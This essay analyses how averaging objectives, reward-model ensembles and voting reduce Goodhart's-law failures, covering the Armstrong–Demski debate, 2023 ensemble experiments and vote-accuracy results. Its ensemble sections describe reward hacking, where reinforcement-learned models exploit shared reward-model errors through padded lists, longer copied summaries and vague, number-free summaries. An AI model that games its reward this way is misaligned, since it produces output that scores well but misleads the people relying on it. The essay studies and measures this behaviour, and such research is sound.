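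Armstrong argues that it isn't one. A robot that walks back and forth spends half its time on the middle square, so each objective earns only one point every four turns. Someone who cares only about the right square, and thinks the two objectives are equally likely to turn out more probable, expects 0.5 points per turn from a robot that commits to one side and 0.25 from one that walks back and forth.

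Picking an objective at random and maximising it also gives 0.5, so this is an optimal policy when the odds are exactly even. At 50.1 per cent, it scores only 0.001 points per turn less than the best single choice. As in every earlier case, it never beats that choice.

This result depends on two features of the example: rewards that never diminish, and squares that serve only one objective. Armstrong changes the first by letting the reward for another turn on a square fall to 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there, which is 0.18 after 100 turns and 0.13 after 1,000. If the robot also discounts future rewards, its best policy returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as neither objective has a probability of zero. After about 3,000 turns on the left, even a robot that is 90 per cent sure of the left objective expects more reward from a first turn on the right than from another turn on the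 left. Armstrong thinks this explains part of the fear of Goodhart's law, because human preferences also have diminishing returns. For example, a world with twice as much friendship but no fun is not as good as one with both.

To change the second feature, Armstrong adds squares that count under both objectives. The table shows a square that offers a compromise and another, from a separate example, that raises the reward under one objective and lowers it under the other. Each also has a mirror image that favours the right objective.

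| Points per turn | Left square | Compromise square | Hostile square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left objective | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Right objective | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Weighted average | 0.501 | 0.600 | 0.702 |

When the compromise square is available, averaging the objectives is better than drawing one. A robot that draws an objective and maximises it goes to the far left or far right and scores 0.5 on average, while a robot that maximises the average goes to the compromise square and scores 0.6. With the hostile square, averaging gives no protection, and the robot settles where the right objective loses a tenth of a point every turn.

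Armstrong adds two more conditions. First, the objectives need a common scale, or one that is easy to satisfy can dominate the average. An objective with a 5 per cent probability and a maximum of 1,000 points contributes up to 50 to the average, while one with a 95 per cent probability and a maximum of 10 contributes at most 9.5. Rescaling fixes this, though Armstrong concedes that every known method adds small distortions. Second, the candidates must include the correct objective, and its probability must not be unfairly low. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to meet, because learning methods tend to favour simple objectives and what people want is complicated.

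### Is the mixture just another proxy?

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* replies to an earlier essay in which Armstrong made similar claims. Demski asks why a mixture of flawed objectives should be safe to maximise if none of the objectives in it is. The mixture is itself somewhat inaccurate. It may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation before it fails, but it could then fail just as badly. The *AISC team report* bases its second-level Goodhart's law on this point.

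Demski also argues that the true objective needs a weight above one half to be sure of any consideration. To see why, put every objective on a scale from 0 to 1 and let the true one have weight w. A policy that fully satisfies the true objective and nothing else has an average of w. A policy that satisfies everything except the true objective has an average of 1 − w, which is higher if w is below one half. If w is above one half, the chosen policy must average at least w, and the other objectives can supply at most 1 − w of that. The true objective therefore gets at least

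(w − (1 − w))/w = 2 − 1/w,

which is a third of its maximum at w = 0.6 and 89 per cent at w = 0.9.

This is a worst case, and Demski expects plausible objectives to overlap, because they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want. But in the discussion under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski explains that the overlap may not help, because the objectives agree about familiar plans, on which there is evidence, and disagree about strange ones. Suppose ten equally likely objectives all give a familiar plan 0.8, while nine of them give a strange plan 1 and the tenth gives it 0. The strange plan has the higher average, 0.9, even though it is worthless if the tenth objective is the true one. There are far more strange plans than familiar ones, so a powerful search is likely to find some like this.

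The usual guarantees for Bayesian methods also assume that the truth is one of the hypotheses. If it isn't, more evidence may not bring the estimates closer to the truth. Demski doubts that human preferences form a single objective, let alone one that a program could include among its hypotheses. Demski prefers methods that learn to correct their own systematic errors, as a calibration curve does, but notes that these offer little protection at extreme scores with few past examples. Demski thinks a chooser facing an adversary also needs to randomise.

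Armstrong agrees that the true objective has to be among the candidates, and hopes to guarantee this by defining it as the output of a specified procedure for working out a person's preferences, so that the list must contain it if it is long enough. The objective does not have to anticipate every future problem, as long as it counts something as a problem once it arises. The procedure could itself be wrong, however. Armstrong accepts in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021) that averaging fails when every candidate objective omits the same important variable. For example, if the candidates include only world GDP and human survival, no weighting of them protects human happiness.

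Armstrong's answer on the weight of one half is stronger. The threshold applies if the true objective is roughly linear in resources, but not if it drops steeply when some key ingredient is missing. A good approximation would then have the same shape and favour balanced plans. Suppose a balanced plan gives each of the ten objectives 0.95. It beats the strange plan's 0.9, because switching to the strange plan gains only 0.05 on each of nine objectives and loses 0.95 on the tenth. In general, sacrificing an objective of weight w raises the weighted average only if the others gain, on average, more than w/(1 − w) times what it loses. So the disagreement is largely about how much the others still have to gain from an extreme plan. Demski would rather not rely on assumptions about resources. Both agree that such extra knowledge reduces the problem, but neither is sure that it removes it.

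Demski mentions that objectives can also be combined by multiplying them, each raised to the power of its weight. A plan that scores zero on any objective then scores zero overall, so the strange plan would lose to either familiar one. But an excellent plan would also score zero overall if it scored zero under a single absurd hypothesis, however improbable.

### Paperclips and staples

A commenter suggests that mixtures should still help when a designer is unsure which measurable quantity leads to the real goal. If the designer measures happiness half by brain endorphins and half by something quite different, a plan that produces real happiness should score reasonably well on both.

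Demski replies with the example of an AI that gives even odds to two objectives, one that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. If a tonne of metal makes one unit of either, the AI has no reason to make half of each, because all paperclips, all staples and an even split have the same expected value of 0.5 units per tonne. The AI might instead invent a "stapleclip" that counts as both, though this may need more metal than either. If a stapleclip needs less than twice as much metal, the AI makes stapleclips. If it needs more than twice as much, the AI gambles on one objective and ignores the other.

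With diminishing returns, the even split does best without any new invention. If each objective is worth the square root of its share of the metal, the average over the two objectives is 0.71 for an even split and 0.5 for either extreme. The commenter replies that the possible measures of happiness aren't like paperclips and staples, because a plan that works through the real cause should raise most of them at once. Averaging then helps for a different reason, because the measures all partly reflect real happiness while their errors may differ.

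### Several scorers for the same thing

The same principle applies when every scorer is trying to measure the same true value. Suppose k scorers rate each candidate, their errors have variance s², and the errors of any two scorers have correlation c. The variance of their average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by k². There are k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of cs², so the result is

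(ks² + k(k − 1)cs²)/k² = s²(c + (1 − c)/k).

With uncorrelated errors, this is the familiar s²/k. With correlated errors, it never falls below cs², however many scorers the chooser adds.

In the equal Gaussian setting, true value and each scorer's error have a standard deviation of 1. Among ten candidates, the one with the highest average score has an expected true value of 1.539/√(1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the scorers' average error.

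| Number of scorers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated errors (c = 0) | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Half-correlated errors (c = 0.5) | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.26 |
| Highly correlated errors (c = 0.9) | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

Two scorers with uncorrelated errors are as good as an unlimited number whose errors are half-correlated.

Unlike a random draw among candidates, averaging the scores both reduces disappointment and raises true value. With five half-correlated scorers, disappointment falls from 1.09 to 0.73. Drawing one of the five scorers at random and taking the candidate it scores highest would not help, because the expected true value would still be 1.09.

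### Mean, median or minimum

An ensemble is a group of models that score or predict the same thing. Users can combine the scores by taking the mean, the median, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The table compares these rules for four answers, each scored by five reward models. The penalty is half the variance among the five scores.

| True value | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
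|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 0 | 4.8 | 6 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the worse one because a single model scores it far too high, and the other rules avoid this mistake. Between the first and third, the minimum and the penalised mean pick the worse answer because a single model scores the better one too low. All four rules rank the last answer highest, although it is worthless.

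If the errors are Gaussian and equally large, the mean is the best of these rules. It contains all the information in the scores about true value, so the remaining differences between scorers are noise. With ten candidates and five scorers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, ranking by the lowest score gives an expected true value of 1.17, compared with 1.22 for the mean.

Cautious ways of combining scores, such as taking the median or minimum, are more useful when single scorers occasionally make enormous errors. If the errors are independent and follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, averaging five scorers makes an extreme overestimate about 25 times rarer. But the tail still falls off at the same rate, so the very highest averages still become uninformative. The median is far too high only if at least three scorers greatly overrate the same candidate, and the minimum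 only if all five do.

In a 2021 essay, Armstrong objects to minimum rules for the related case of several possible objectives. Suppose one of a trillion trillion variables is essential, but nobody knows which. A minimum rule treats them all as essential. If one of them is already in a bad state, an agent following the rule will give up any amount of value elsewhere for a tiny chance of improving it. Armstrong argues that anyone who knows why the minimum would work can build that knowledge into a weighted average, which can also account for the value lost through caution. A commenter replies that the worst case is the right one to consider when an enemy chooses it, as when someone lays landmines along the routes a vehicle might take.

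### Two experiments from 2023

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three of these rules in a setting much like that of Gao and colleagues. The researchers used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. They then trained five small proxies on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

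They then selected among up to 12,500 answers, mostly using proxies with 44 million parameters. All three ensemble rules raised the final gold score over that of the average single proxy, by up to about 30 per cent with correct labels and up to about 75 per cent with a quarter of the labels wrong. As the number of answers grew, the gold score did not decline under the minimum or the penalised mean, but it did decline under the plain mean when labels were wrong.

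In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalised mean reduced the decline in gold score but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty. A penalty strength of 0.01 was enough and didn't notably reduce performance. A single proxy needed a strength of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final result. Disagreement among the five proxies may explain why the plain mean did worse. With wrong labels, the variance among their scores grew about two and a half times during training on the mean, but only by about 20 per cent during training on the penalised mean. Training on the mean evidently led to answers that some of the proxies overrated.

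*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compares ensembles whose members come from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch on general text at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and then fine-tuned each one five separate times as a reward model.

On familiar data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time. The answers one model scored highest also got higher scores from models that shared its pretraining run than from models that didn't, so sharing a pretraining run makes errors more correlated.

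The table shows how often the summary of a Reddit post chosen by the largest models beat an ordinary one, according to a still larger reward model.

| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining runs | 90% |

Separate pretraining more than doubled the gain from averaging, as the formula predicts if separate pretraining lowers c. It also takes a lot of compute, whereas fine-tuning the same model five times takes fairly little.

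The two teams disagree about which rule is best. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum worse overall. They compared at most 64 answers, while Coste and colleagues compared up to 12,500, using much smaller proxies and many wrong labels, so there were far more chances to select an answer because of one model's large mistake. This probably explains most of the disagreement. It also fits an exception in Eisenstein and colleagues' results, where the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for the smaller models on the Reddit task.

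The minimum and the median also require comparable scales. Training on pairs of answers fixes only the difference between their scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a given question. This doesn't affect a ranking by the mean, since every answer's mean shifts equally. But if one model scores every answer ten points higher than the others do, its scores never affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that keeps the scores of each pair centred near zero.

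### Errors that all the scorers share

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because vaguer summaries make fewer claims that could be wrong. Training against single reward models produced the same habits, so averaging did not prevent them.

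The formula shows why disagreement is a poor warning sign here. Each scorer's error has a shared part with variance cs² and a private part with variance (1 − c)s². Averaging reduces only the private part. If c is 0.5, the shared part makes up half of a single scorer's error variance but five sixths of the error variance in the mean of five scorers. The spread among the scores depends only on the private parts, so a penalty on that spread doesn't respond to a shared error, however large.

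The value of c can also differ between candidates. Reward models that disagree about ordinary answers may still extrapolate in the same direction for unusual ones, which strong optimisation tends to select. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest this is why their ensembles failed, and recommend measuring how far an answer lies from the training data.

Shared errors can also distort the evaluation. The larger reward model that judged the results was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, ensembles still beat single models, but further reinforcement learning made the answers worse in more cases than under the larger reward model.

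These experiments used small models by current standards, so their percentages are a poor guide to today's reward models. Much of the later work has tried to reduce the computation that ensembles require. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives a single reward model three output layers, each producing its own score. With this model, reinforcement learning largely avoided the decline that occurred with a single score. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three ensemble members to four, and little after that, but the paper cites them as finding no benefit from a fourth or fifth member and therefore uses only three outputs.

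According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers have averaged the parameters of several reward models into one model, or combined specialised sub-models inside a larger one. Many of these savings come from sharing most of the network or its pretraining, which probably also makes the models' errors more alike.

Adding a different kind of scorer may help more than adding more of the same kind. In the Gaussian example with ten candidates, five half-correlated scorers give an expected true value of 1.22, and an unlimited number of them would give 1.26. Adding one equally noisy scorer to the five, with errors unrelated to theirs and a weight of 37.5 per cent, raises the value from 1.22 to 1.31. For a program, that scorer could be a set of tests, and for a summary, a person who checks it against the original.

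## Blending or voting on the candidates themselves

Blending candidates, such as by taking the midpoint of two budgets, creates a new candidate, whereas a random draw picks an existing one. The blend can be better or worse than all the original candidates, depending on how true value changes between them.

### Jensen's inequality

Let x be a candidate's position, such as the size of a budget, and V(x) its true value. Suppose V is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs above the graph. Jensen's inequality then says that

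V(Σ wᵢxᵢ) ≥ Σ wᵢV(xᵢ)

for any weights wᵢ that add up to one. The left side is the true value of the blend, and the right side is the expected true value of a random draw with the same weights. For a convex V, whose graph never runs above such a line, the inequality points the other way.

Suppose two candidates lie at −1 and +1, and their blend lies at 0. If the true value is −x², each candidate is worth −1, so a coin toss between them is also worth −1, while the blend is worth 0. If the true value is instead −(x² − 1)², which peaks at −1 and +1 and dips between them, each candidate is worth 0 and the blend is worth −1.

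Jensen's inequality compares the blend with a random draw, not with the best candidate. If true value is −x² and the candidates lie at 0 and 2, they are worth 0 and −4. The blend at 1 is worth −1, which beats the random draw's average of −2 but loses to the first candidate. Whether blending helps also depends on where the candidates lie on the landscape. With the two peaks, candidates at 0.8 and 1.2 are worth −0.13 and −0.19, and their blend at 1 is worth 0 because both candidates lie on the same peak.

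When true value is minus the squared distance from a target, the candidates' average squared distance from the target equals the blend's squared distance from the target plus the candidates' average squared distance from the blend. That last term is how much the blend beats a random draw on average, so blending gains more when the candidates differ more.

### Averaging the best points of a search

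Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that generate many candidates, keep the best, and build new ones from them. *On averaging the best samples in evolutionary computation* (Meunier, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2020) studies a single round of such a search. The program samples λ points uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball of radius r, ranks them by their squared distance from an unknown best point, and returns either the top-ranked point or the average of the top μ. The ranking contains no errors, so any difference between the two results comes from the averaging.

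Their theorem covers searches in at least two dimensions where the best point is the centre of the ball. In that case, the average of the top μ points has a smaller expected squared distance from the centre than the top point does, for every μ from 2 to λ − 1. In one dimension, their exact formula shows that averaging the top two points does as well as taking the top one, and averaging more points does worse.

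Placing the best point at the centre makes averaging look better than it is, because even averaging all the points and ignoring their ranks would give a result near the centre. Meunier and colleagues therefore also analyse a best point away from the centre. The table gives results from their formulas for 1,000 points in a five-dimensional ball of radius 1, with the best point a third of the way from the centre to the edge.

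| Returned point | Expected squared distance from the best point |
|---|---|
| One point at random | 0.83 |
| Average of all 1,000 | 0.11 |
| Top-ranked point | 0.056 |
| Average of the top 10 | 0.012 |
| Average of the top 100 | 0.003 |

Averaging everything beats a random draw, as Jensen's inequality requires, but it ends up near the centre of the ball and loses to the top-ranked point. Averaging the top 100 does far better than both. Those 100 points surround the best point on all sides, so their errors largely cancel. If the next-ranked point has a squared distance of h, their average has an expected squared distance of

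(h/μ) · d/(d + 2).

The advantage of averaging grows with the number of samples, λ. The expected squared distance shrinks as λ^(−2/d) for the top-ranked point and as 1/λ for the average of a suitable fixed share of the samples. In five dimensions, halving it takes 5.7 times as many samples with the top-ranked point and twice as many with the average.

The share of points averaged has to be smaller than (1 − ε)^d, where ε is the best point's distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius. Otherwise the region around the best point that would hold the top points extends past the edge of the sampled ball, and their average shifts towards the centre. For ε = 1/3, the limit is 13 per cent in five dimensions but only 0.004 per cent in 25. Meunier and colleagues concede that people rarely know ε in practice.

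The theorem also assumes a single, symmetrical bowl. *Asymptotic convergence rates for averaging strategies* (Meunier, Legheraba and colleagues, 2021) extends it to most smooth functions with one best point, including lopsided ones. On a lopsided function, the average of a fixed share of top-ranked points settles at the middle of a lopsided region instead of at the best point, so the share has to shrink as the sample grows. In five dimensions, the number of points to average grows only about 3.7-fold when the sample grows a hundredfold. The gain over taking the top-ranked point is also smaller than in the symmetrical case. The expected squared distance from the best point shrinks as λ^(−4/7) with averaging, compared with λ^(−2/5) for the top-ranked point.

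If the function has two separate basins, the average may land on the ridge between them. The 2020 paper uses a geometric check to avoid this. The program adds points from best to worst and stops when a new point falls inside the region enclosed by the better ones. A worse point surrounded by better ones means the function has a bump there, so averaging across it is risky.

Meunier and colleagues tested the rules on four functions in 3, 25 and 200 dimensions. The version with the check did best in most settings, but only slightly better than an older rule that averages at most d points. Without the check, averaging sometimes did extremely well and sometimes failed badly, especially in three dimensions. The check made results worse in 25 dimensions on the Rastrigin function, a large bowl covered in small bumps, because it was better to ignore the bumps and average across them.

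### Voting on answers

A program can combine several answers to a multiple-choice question by returning the most common one, even though they can't be averaged. Researchers call this self-consistency when all the answers come from one language model.

A vote returns one of the sampled answers, but it can be right more often than any of them because the number of matching answers is new evidence about each one. In effect, the count is a proxy score, which can mislead like any other proxy, and the vote takes the top scorer.

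Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 11 independent attempts are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a random draw. On a harder question, where each attempt is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a random draw. With 101 attempts, the majority is right 98 per cent of the time on the easier question and 2 per cent on the harder one.

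Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, supports voting. It assumes that voters are independent and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. It concludes that huge groups are infallible, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) considers untenable and a reason to doubt the premises.

To win a vote among more than two possible answers, the right one needs only to be more common than each wrong one. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a fact-checking task, where the language model GPT-3.5 gave the right answer to one question 34 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 56 per cent of the time. Taking more votes on that question makes the wrong answer almost certain to win. If the wrong answers had been spread across several options, 34 per cent could have been enough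 for the right answer to win.

### Why more votes can lower accuracy

Now suppose half the questions are easy, with an 85 per cent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 40 per cent chance.

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions right | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Hard questions right | 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% | 2% |
| All questions right | 62.5% | 64.6% | 64.5% | 62.2% | 51% |

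Three votes beat a single random answer, but 11 do slightly worse than a single answer and 101 do much worse. Adding votes quickly raises accuracy on the easy questions until it can't rise further. On the hard questions, the chance of a correct answer is closer to even, so accuracy falls slowly and keeps falling after the easy questions stop improving.

Chen and colleagues prove this for two-answer questions. Let α be the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ the chances of a right answer on easy and hard ones. If p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and the first extra votes help, accuracy rises and then falls, with its peak at about

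K* = 2 · log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

votes. In the example this is 3.96, between the two best columns of the table. If p₁ + p₂ is below 1, accuracy can fall first and rise later. The theorem as printed has the conditions on α the wrong way round, but the paper's own lemma and simulations agree with the version here.

Chen and colleagues tested voting with GPT-3.5 in 2024. On 500 fact-checking questions, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000. On high-school physics questions, accuracy also rose and then fell with plain voting, but it fell and then rose when the model first discarded answers it judged wrong. The researchers could predict the best number of votes from a small sample of questions with known answers.

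A newer experiment separates the two kinds of question. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares voting with selection by a trained verifier, a model that scores answers for correctness. It uses 32 answers per question and leaves out questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong.

| Questions | Random answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
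| Grade-school maths, most answers right | 84.8% | 99.7% |
| Grade-school maths, most answers wrong | 21.7% | 19.3% |
| Number puzzles, most answers right | 81.6% | 99.1% |
| Number puzzles, most answers wrong | 19.6% | 38.8% |

On the number puzzles, voting was right almost twice as often as a random draw, although the paper describes it as no better than random when right answers are in the minority. The wrong answers were presumably scattered, so a minority could still win. Over all the puzzles, the verifier cut the error rate from 24.7 to 3.1 per cent. On the grade-school questions it barely beat voting, at 76.5 per cent against 75.4, because it did worse than voting wherever most answers were right.

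### Combining votes with scores

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines voting, which ignores how good each answer looks, with best-of-n, which ignores how many answers agree. The method samples N answers and scores each with a reward model. It then draws many random subsets of size m from these N, with replacement, picks the highest-scoring answer in each subset, and returns the answer picked most often.

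Suppose six solutions to a maths problem, ranked from highest to lowest score, give the answers 12, 15, 15, 20, 20 and 20. Best-of-6 returns 12, and a vote returns 20. With subsets of two, the six solutions win with probabilities 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 in 36. The answer 15 therefore wins 16 times in 36, 12 wins 11 times and 20 wins 9 times, so the method returns 15.

The method is a vote in which better-scoring solutions count for more. When the subset size m is 1, it is an ordinary vote, and as m grows it approaches best-of-N. A subset size of N is already too large, because the top scorer appears in 63 per cent of the subsets and wins all of them. Rakhsha and colleagues recommend either √N or a value the program chooses by comparing results at neighbouring subset sizes. With 128 solutions and subsets of 11, the top scorer has 8 per cent of the vote and the top 11 together have 63 per cent.

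Voting on the winners of repeated best-of-m rounds helps when best-of-m is unreliable but picks the right answer more often than any other. If the right answer wins 45 per cent of the rounds and no wrong answer wins more than 20 per cent, the vote picks the right answer. Rakhsha and colleagues found that best-of-64 had between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of success on about 175 of 500 maths questions, so voting could improve results on some of them.

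The method beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations of three answer-writing models, two reward models and five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers for one pair of models with 128 answers per question. The weighted vote adds up the reward-model scores of all solutions that share an answer.

| Method | Competition maths | Chemistry | Grade-school maths | Common sense |
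|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 64.0 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 77.7 |
| Vote | 66.4 | 52.5 | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Weighted vote | 67.5 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| Majority of the Bests | 70.0 | 56.5 | 82.9 | 77.4 |

The largest gain over best-of-n on competition maths was 11.4 points, with a different pair of models, but the simpler weighted vote did equally well there. The weighted vote's collapse on common-sense questions may come from where zero falls on the scoring scale, because if scores are negative, every extra solution that reaches an answer lowers that answer's total. Majority of the Bests uses only the order of the scores, so it avoids this problem.

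On hard questions, a wrong answer may be the most frequent winner. The method then returns it almost every time, while best-of-n would sometimes be right by luck. The method also does worse than best-of-n when right answers are rare and the reward model is accurate, because a subset of m may contain no right answer even though the full sample does.

### Recent comparisons with best-of-n

Comparing voting and best-of-n with the same score isolates the effect of combining answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does this for AI agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents, using a score for how well an answer is grounded in the documents the agent retrieved. With eight attempts per question, taking the top scorer was right 69.3 per cent of the time, and a vote weighted by the score was right 74.0 per cent of the time. A plain vote was right 67.3 per cent of the time and a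 single attempt 59.2 per cent. Some wrong answers looked well grounded, and just one of these can make best-of-n fail by getting the highest score.

With a score based on the model's confidence, the gap was wider, at 60.7 per cent for the top scorer and 70.0 per cent for the weighted vote. With four attempts, the top scorer had done slightly better, at 61.5 per cent.

Voting doesn't always beat selection by a separate verifier model. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which covers questions about videos, selection beat voting by 7.9 points on one benchmark, tied on another and lost by 3.3 points on a third, where voting was already right 91 per cent of the time. How often the vote missed correct answers among the samples was a poor predictor of how much selection helped.

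A vote also needs a way to tell when two answers are the same. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents that operate websites voted on each next action. On one benchmark, their success rate fell from 22.6 per cent with one candidate action to 15.1 per cent with 20, probably because the agents described the same action in different words and so split the vote.

### Correlated mistakes

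Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they heard the same lying witness. The encyclopedia's article calls such influences common causes and describes a dilemma they create for jury theorems. Given fixed evidence, the votes may be independent, but some evidence is so misleading that most jurors vote wrongly. Averaged over all cases, jurors are usually competent, but their votes are correlated.

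The table of easy and hard questions has the same structure. A model's sampled answers to any one question are independent, but across the whole set, the correctness of two answers to the same question has a correlation of 0.22, because both are more likely to be right when the question is easy. The harm on hard questions and the harm from correlated mistakes are therefore the same effect.

A common way to express correlation is the effective number of votes. As with averaged scores, N votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

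N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), an analysis of a mathematics competition for AI, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6. It also reports that giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy, an obvious remedy, did not work.

The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, and it can make a vote look more reliable than it is. In the example with easy and hard questions, 101 votes count as about 4.5 independent ones. Five independent votes with the same average accuracy, 62.5 per cent, would produce a correct majority 72 per cent of the time. The majority of the 101 votes is correct 51 per cent of the time, less often than a single answer.

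Using different models reduces the correlation somewhat. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured an average correlation of 0.68 between answers from one model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 between models from different families. Liu then had one model write 12 answers to each question and compared ways of choosing among them. In one method, a panel of models from different developers each solved the question once without seeing the 12 answers, and Liu took the answer the panel favoured.

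| Way of choosing | MATH-500 (maths) | AIME 2024 (hard maths) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scores its own answers | 93.2% | 30.0% | 26.3% |
| Vote among the 12 | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Four trained reward models | 92.8–95.6% | 33.3–56.7% | 26.8–32.3% |
| Panel's vote | 96.6% | 56.7% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 53.0% |

The AIME column covers only 30 questions, and the panel's lead over the ordinary vote there is six questions. Part of that lead could come from stronger panel members. Liu checked this by comparing panels of equal size and average accuracy, and panels of different models still beat repeated samples from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME. More samples from the same model helped little after about eight.

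Different models still share some misconceptions. Liu found that the whole panel gave the same wrong answer to 3 per cent of the GPQA questions and 14 per cent of the questions in a broader knowledge test. As with reward-model ensembles, checking for disagreement can't detect these errors. Liu also notes that a panel doesn't beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates that limit with a vote among 15 models, which was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The vote did worse although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Using the best model alone is the better choice for someone who knows which one it is.

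More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies language models that judge other models' work. Ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Among the most accurate judges, the correlation was 0.56, even between models from different developers. The best panel tested combined these judges with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.
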